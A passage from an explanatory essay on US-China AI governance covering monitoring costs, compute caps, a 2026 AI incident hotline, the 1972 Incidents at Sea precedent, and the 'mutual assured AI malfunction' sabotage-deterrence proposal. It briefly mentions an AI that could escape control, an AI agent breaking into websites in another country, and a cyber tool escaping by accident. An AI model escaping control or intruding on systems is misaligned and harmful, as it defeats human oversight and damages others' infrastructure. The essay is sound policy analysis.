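The basic argument is more convincing than the numbers, and secrecy strengthens it. Gan counts only the resources monitoring uses, not the military secrets inspectors might learn. If losing those secrets hurts a country as much as spending the resources, monitoring does twice the harm, which in the example is enough to prevent any agreement.

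One answer is to limit the growth of computing power, and two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would cap chip production. Caps would delay the problem Gan describes, but they would not address gains in efficiency. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer chips, so a dangerous project can fit into a smaller building, which satellites are less likely to spot. Some researchers therefore want to restrict certain AI research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking such restrictions, including some aimed at covert projects, but a promising idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

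### A line for incidents

The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to much more modest measures. On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference was that the American statement used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

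Neither announcement defined "incident". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country would be a likely reason to call. He added that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can't warn a rival about an incident it doesn't know about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

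By 11 November, according to Sputnik, Bessent was describing a direct channel for either side to warn the other promptly. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major military actions". These are very different promises, because a drone that attacks a single lorry without human involvement might break the first but not the second.

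VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes further than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons, but that account rests on his word. The two leaders could put an agreement in writing in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

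The best precedent for the incident channel is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships had been harassing each other for years. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and to signal what they were about to do, and it barred them from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

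The two secretive navies could accept the agreement largely because neither had to give up a ship or reveal how its weapons worked. Serious incidents became rarer, although better relations in the 1970s may partly explain this. Some still happened, as in 1988, when Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

A similar agreement could work for armed drones near a border or a disputed island. The two sides could agree on distances, warning signals and areas where drones may not fly, and each could see whether the other complied. It would work less well for software. A captain in 1972 could see which ship had turned towards him, but a network engineer may need weeks to work out who sent an intruding program and whether the intrusion was deliberate.

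A caller's claim that a cyber tool escaped by accident proves little by itself. The claim is more believable if the call comes before the victim has noticed anything and includes instructions for stopping the tool, which an attacker would rarely want to give away.

A crisis hotline works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Under the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, naval officers met every year whether or not there was a crisis. Regular meetings on AI, with the same technical staff each time, would probably help more than a hotline.

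### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, proposed a much harsher way to restrain a rival. They argue that no great power would let another build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. A threatened power would try to sabotage the project, perhaps by corrupting the training run through a cyberattack and, if that failed, by bombing the data centre. A government that expects this has little reason to start such a project. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

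The idea is attractive because it needs no treaty and no trust. The three also want to make the threat less dangerous, for example by building data centres far from cities and making clear beforehand which projects would provoke an attack.

But a state can't sabotage a project it can't find, so deterrence of this kind depends, as Teague and colleagues note, on locating a rival's computing power. Even when a site is known, its purpose may be unclear, because a data centre training a superintelligence may look from outside much like one answering customers' questions. A government that guesses wrongly might ignore the dangerous project or bomb a harmless one. The threat of sabotage also gives every state a reason to hide its most important work underground, and that secrecy would defeat the deterrent.

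Defenders of deterrence can reply that it doesn't require certain detection. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of being caught was enough, even though a cheat who was caught merely returned to a race. If sabotage left the cheat with nothing, the chance needed would fall to about 22 per cent. Spies might manage that against a project with thousands of staff. But the calculation holds only if the other side would carry out its threat. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, and a leader who is only fairly sure what is inside would have good reason to hesitate.

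Sabotage would also create a new way to mistake an accident for an attack. Meta's training run broke down every few hours without any sabotage. If governments expected rivals to corrupt their training runs, engineers who couldn't explain a failure would have to consider a foreign attack, and a nervous government might retaliate when the real cause was a faulty cable.

The threat of attack is irrelevant to most military AI in use today, because nobody would risk a war to destroy a targeting tool that fits in a shipping container, and the army that owns it knows this.
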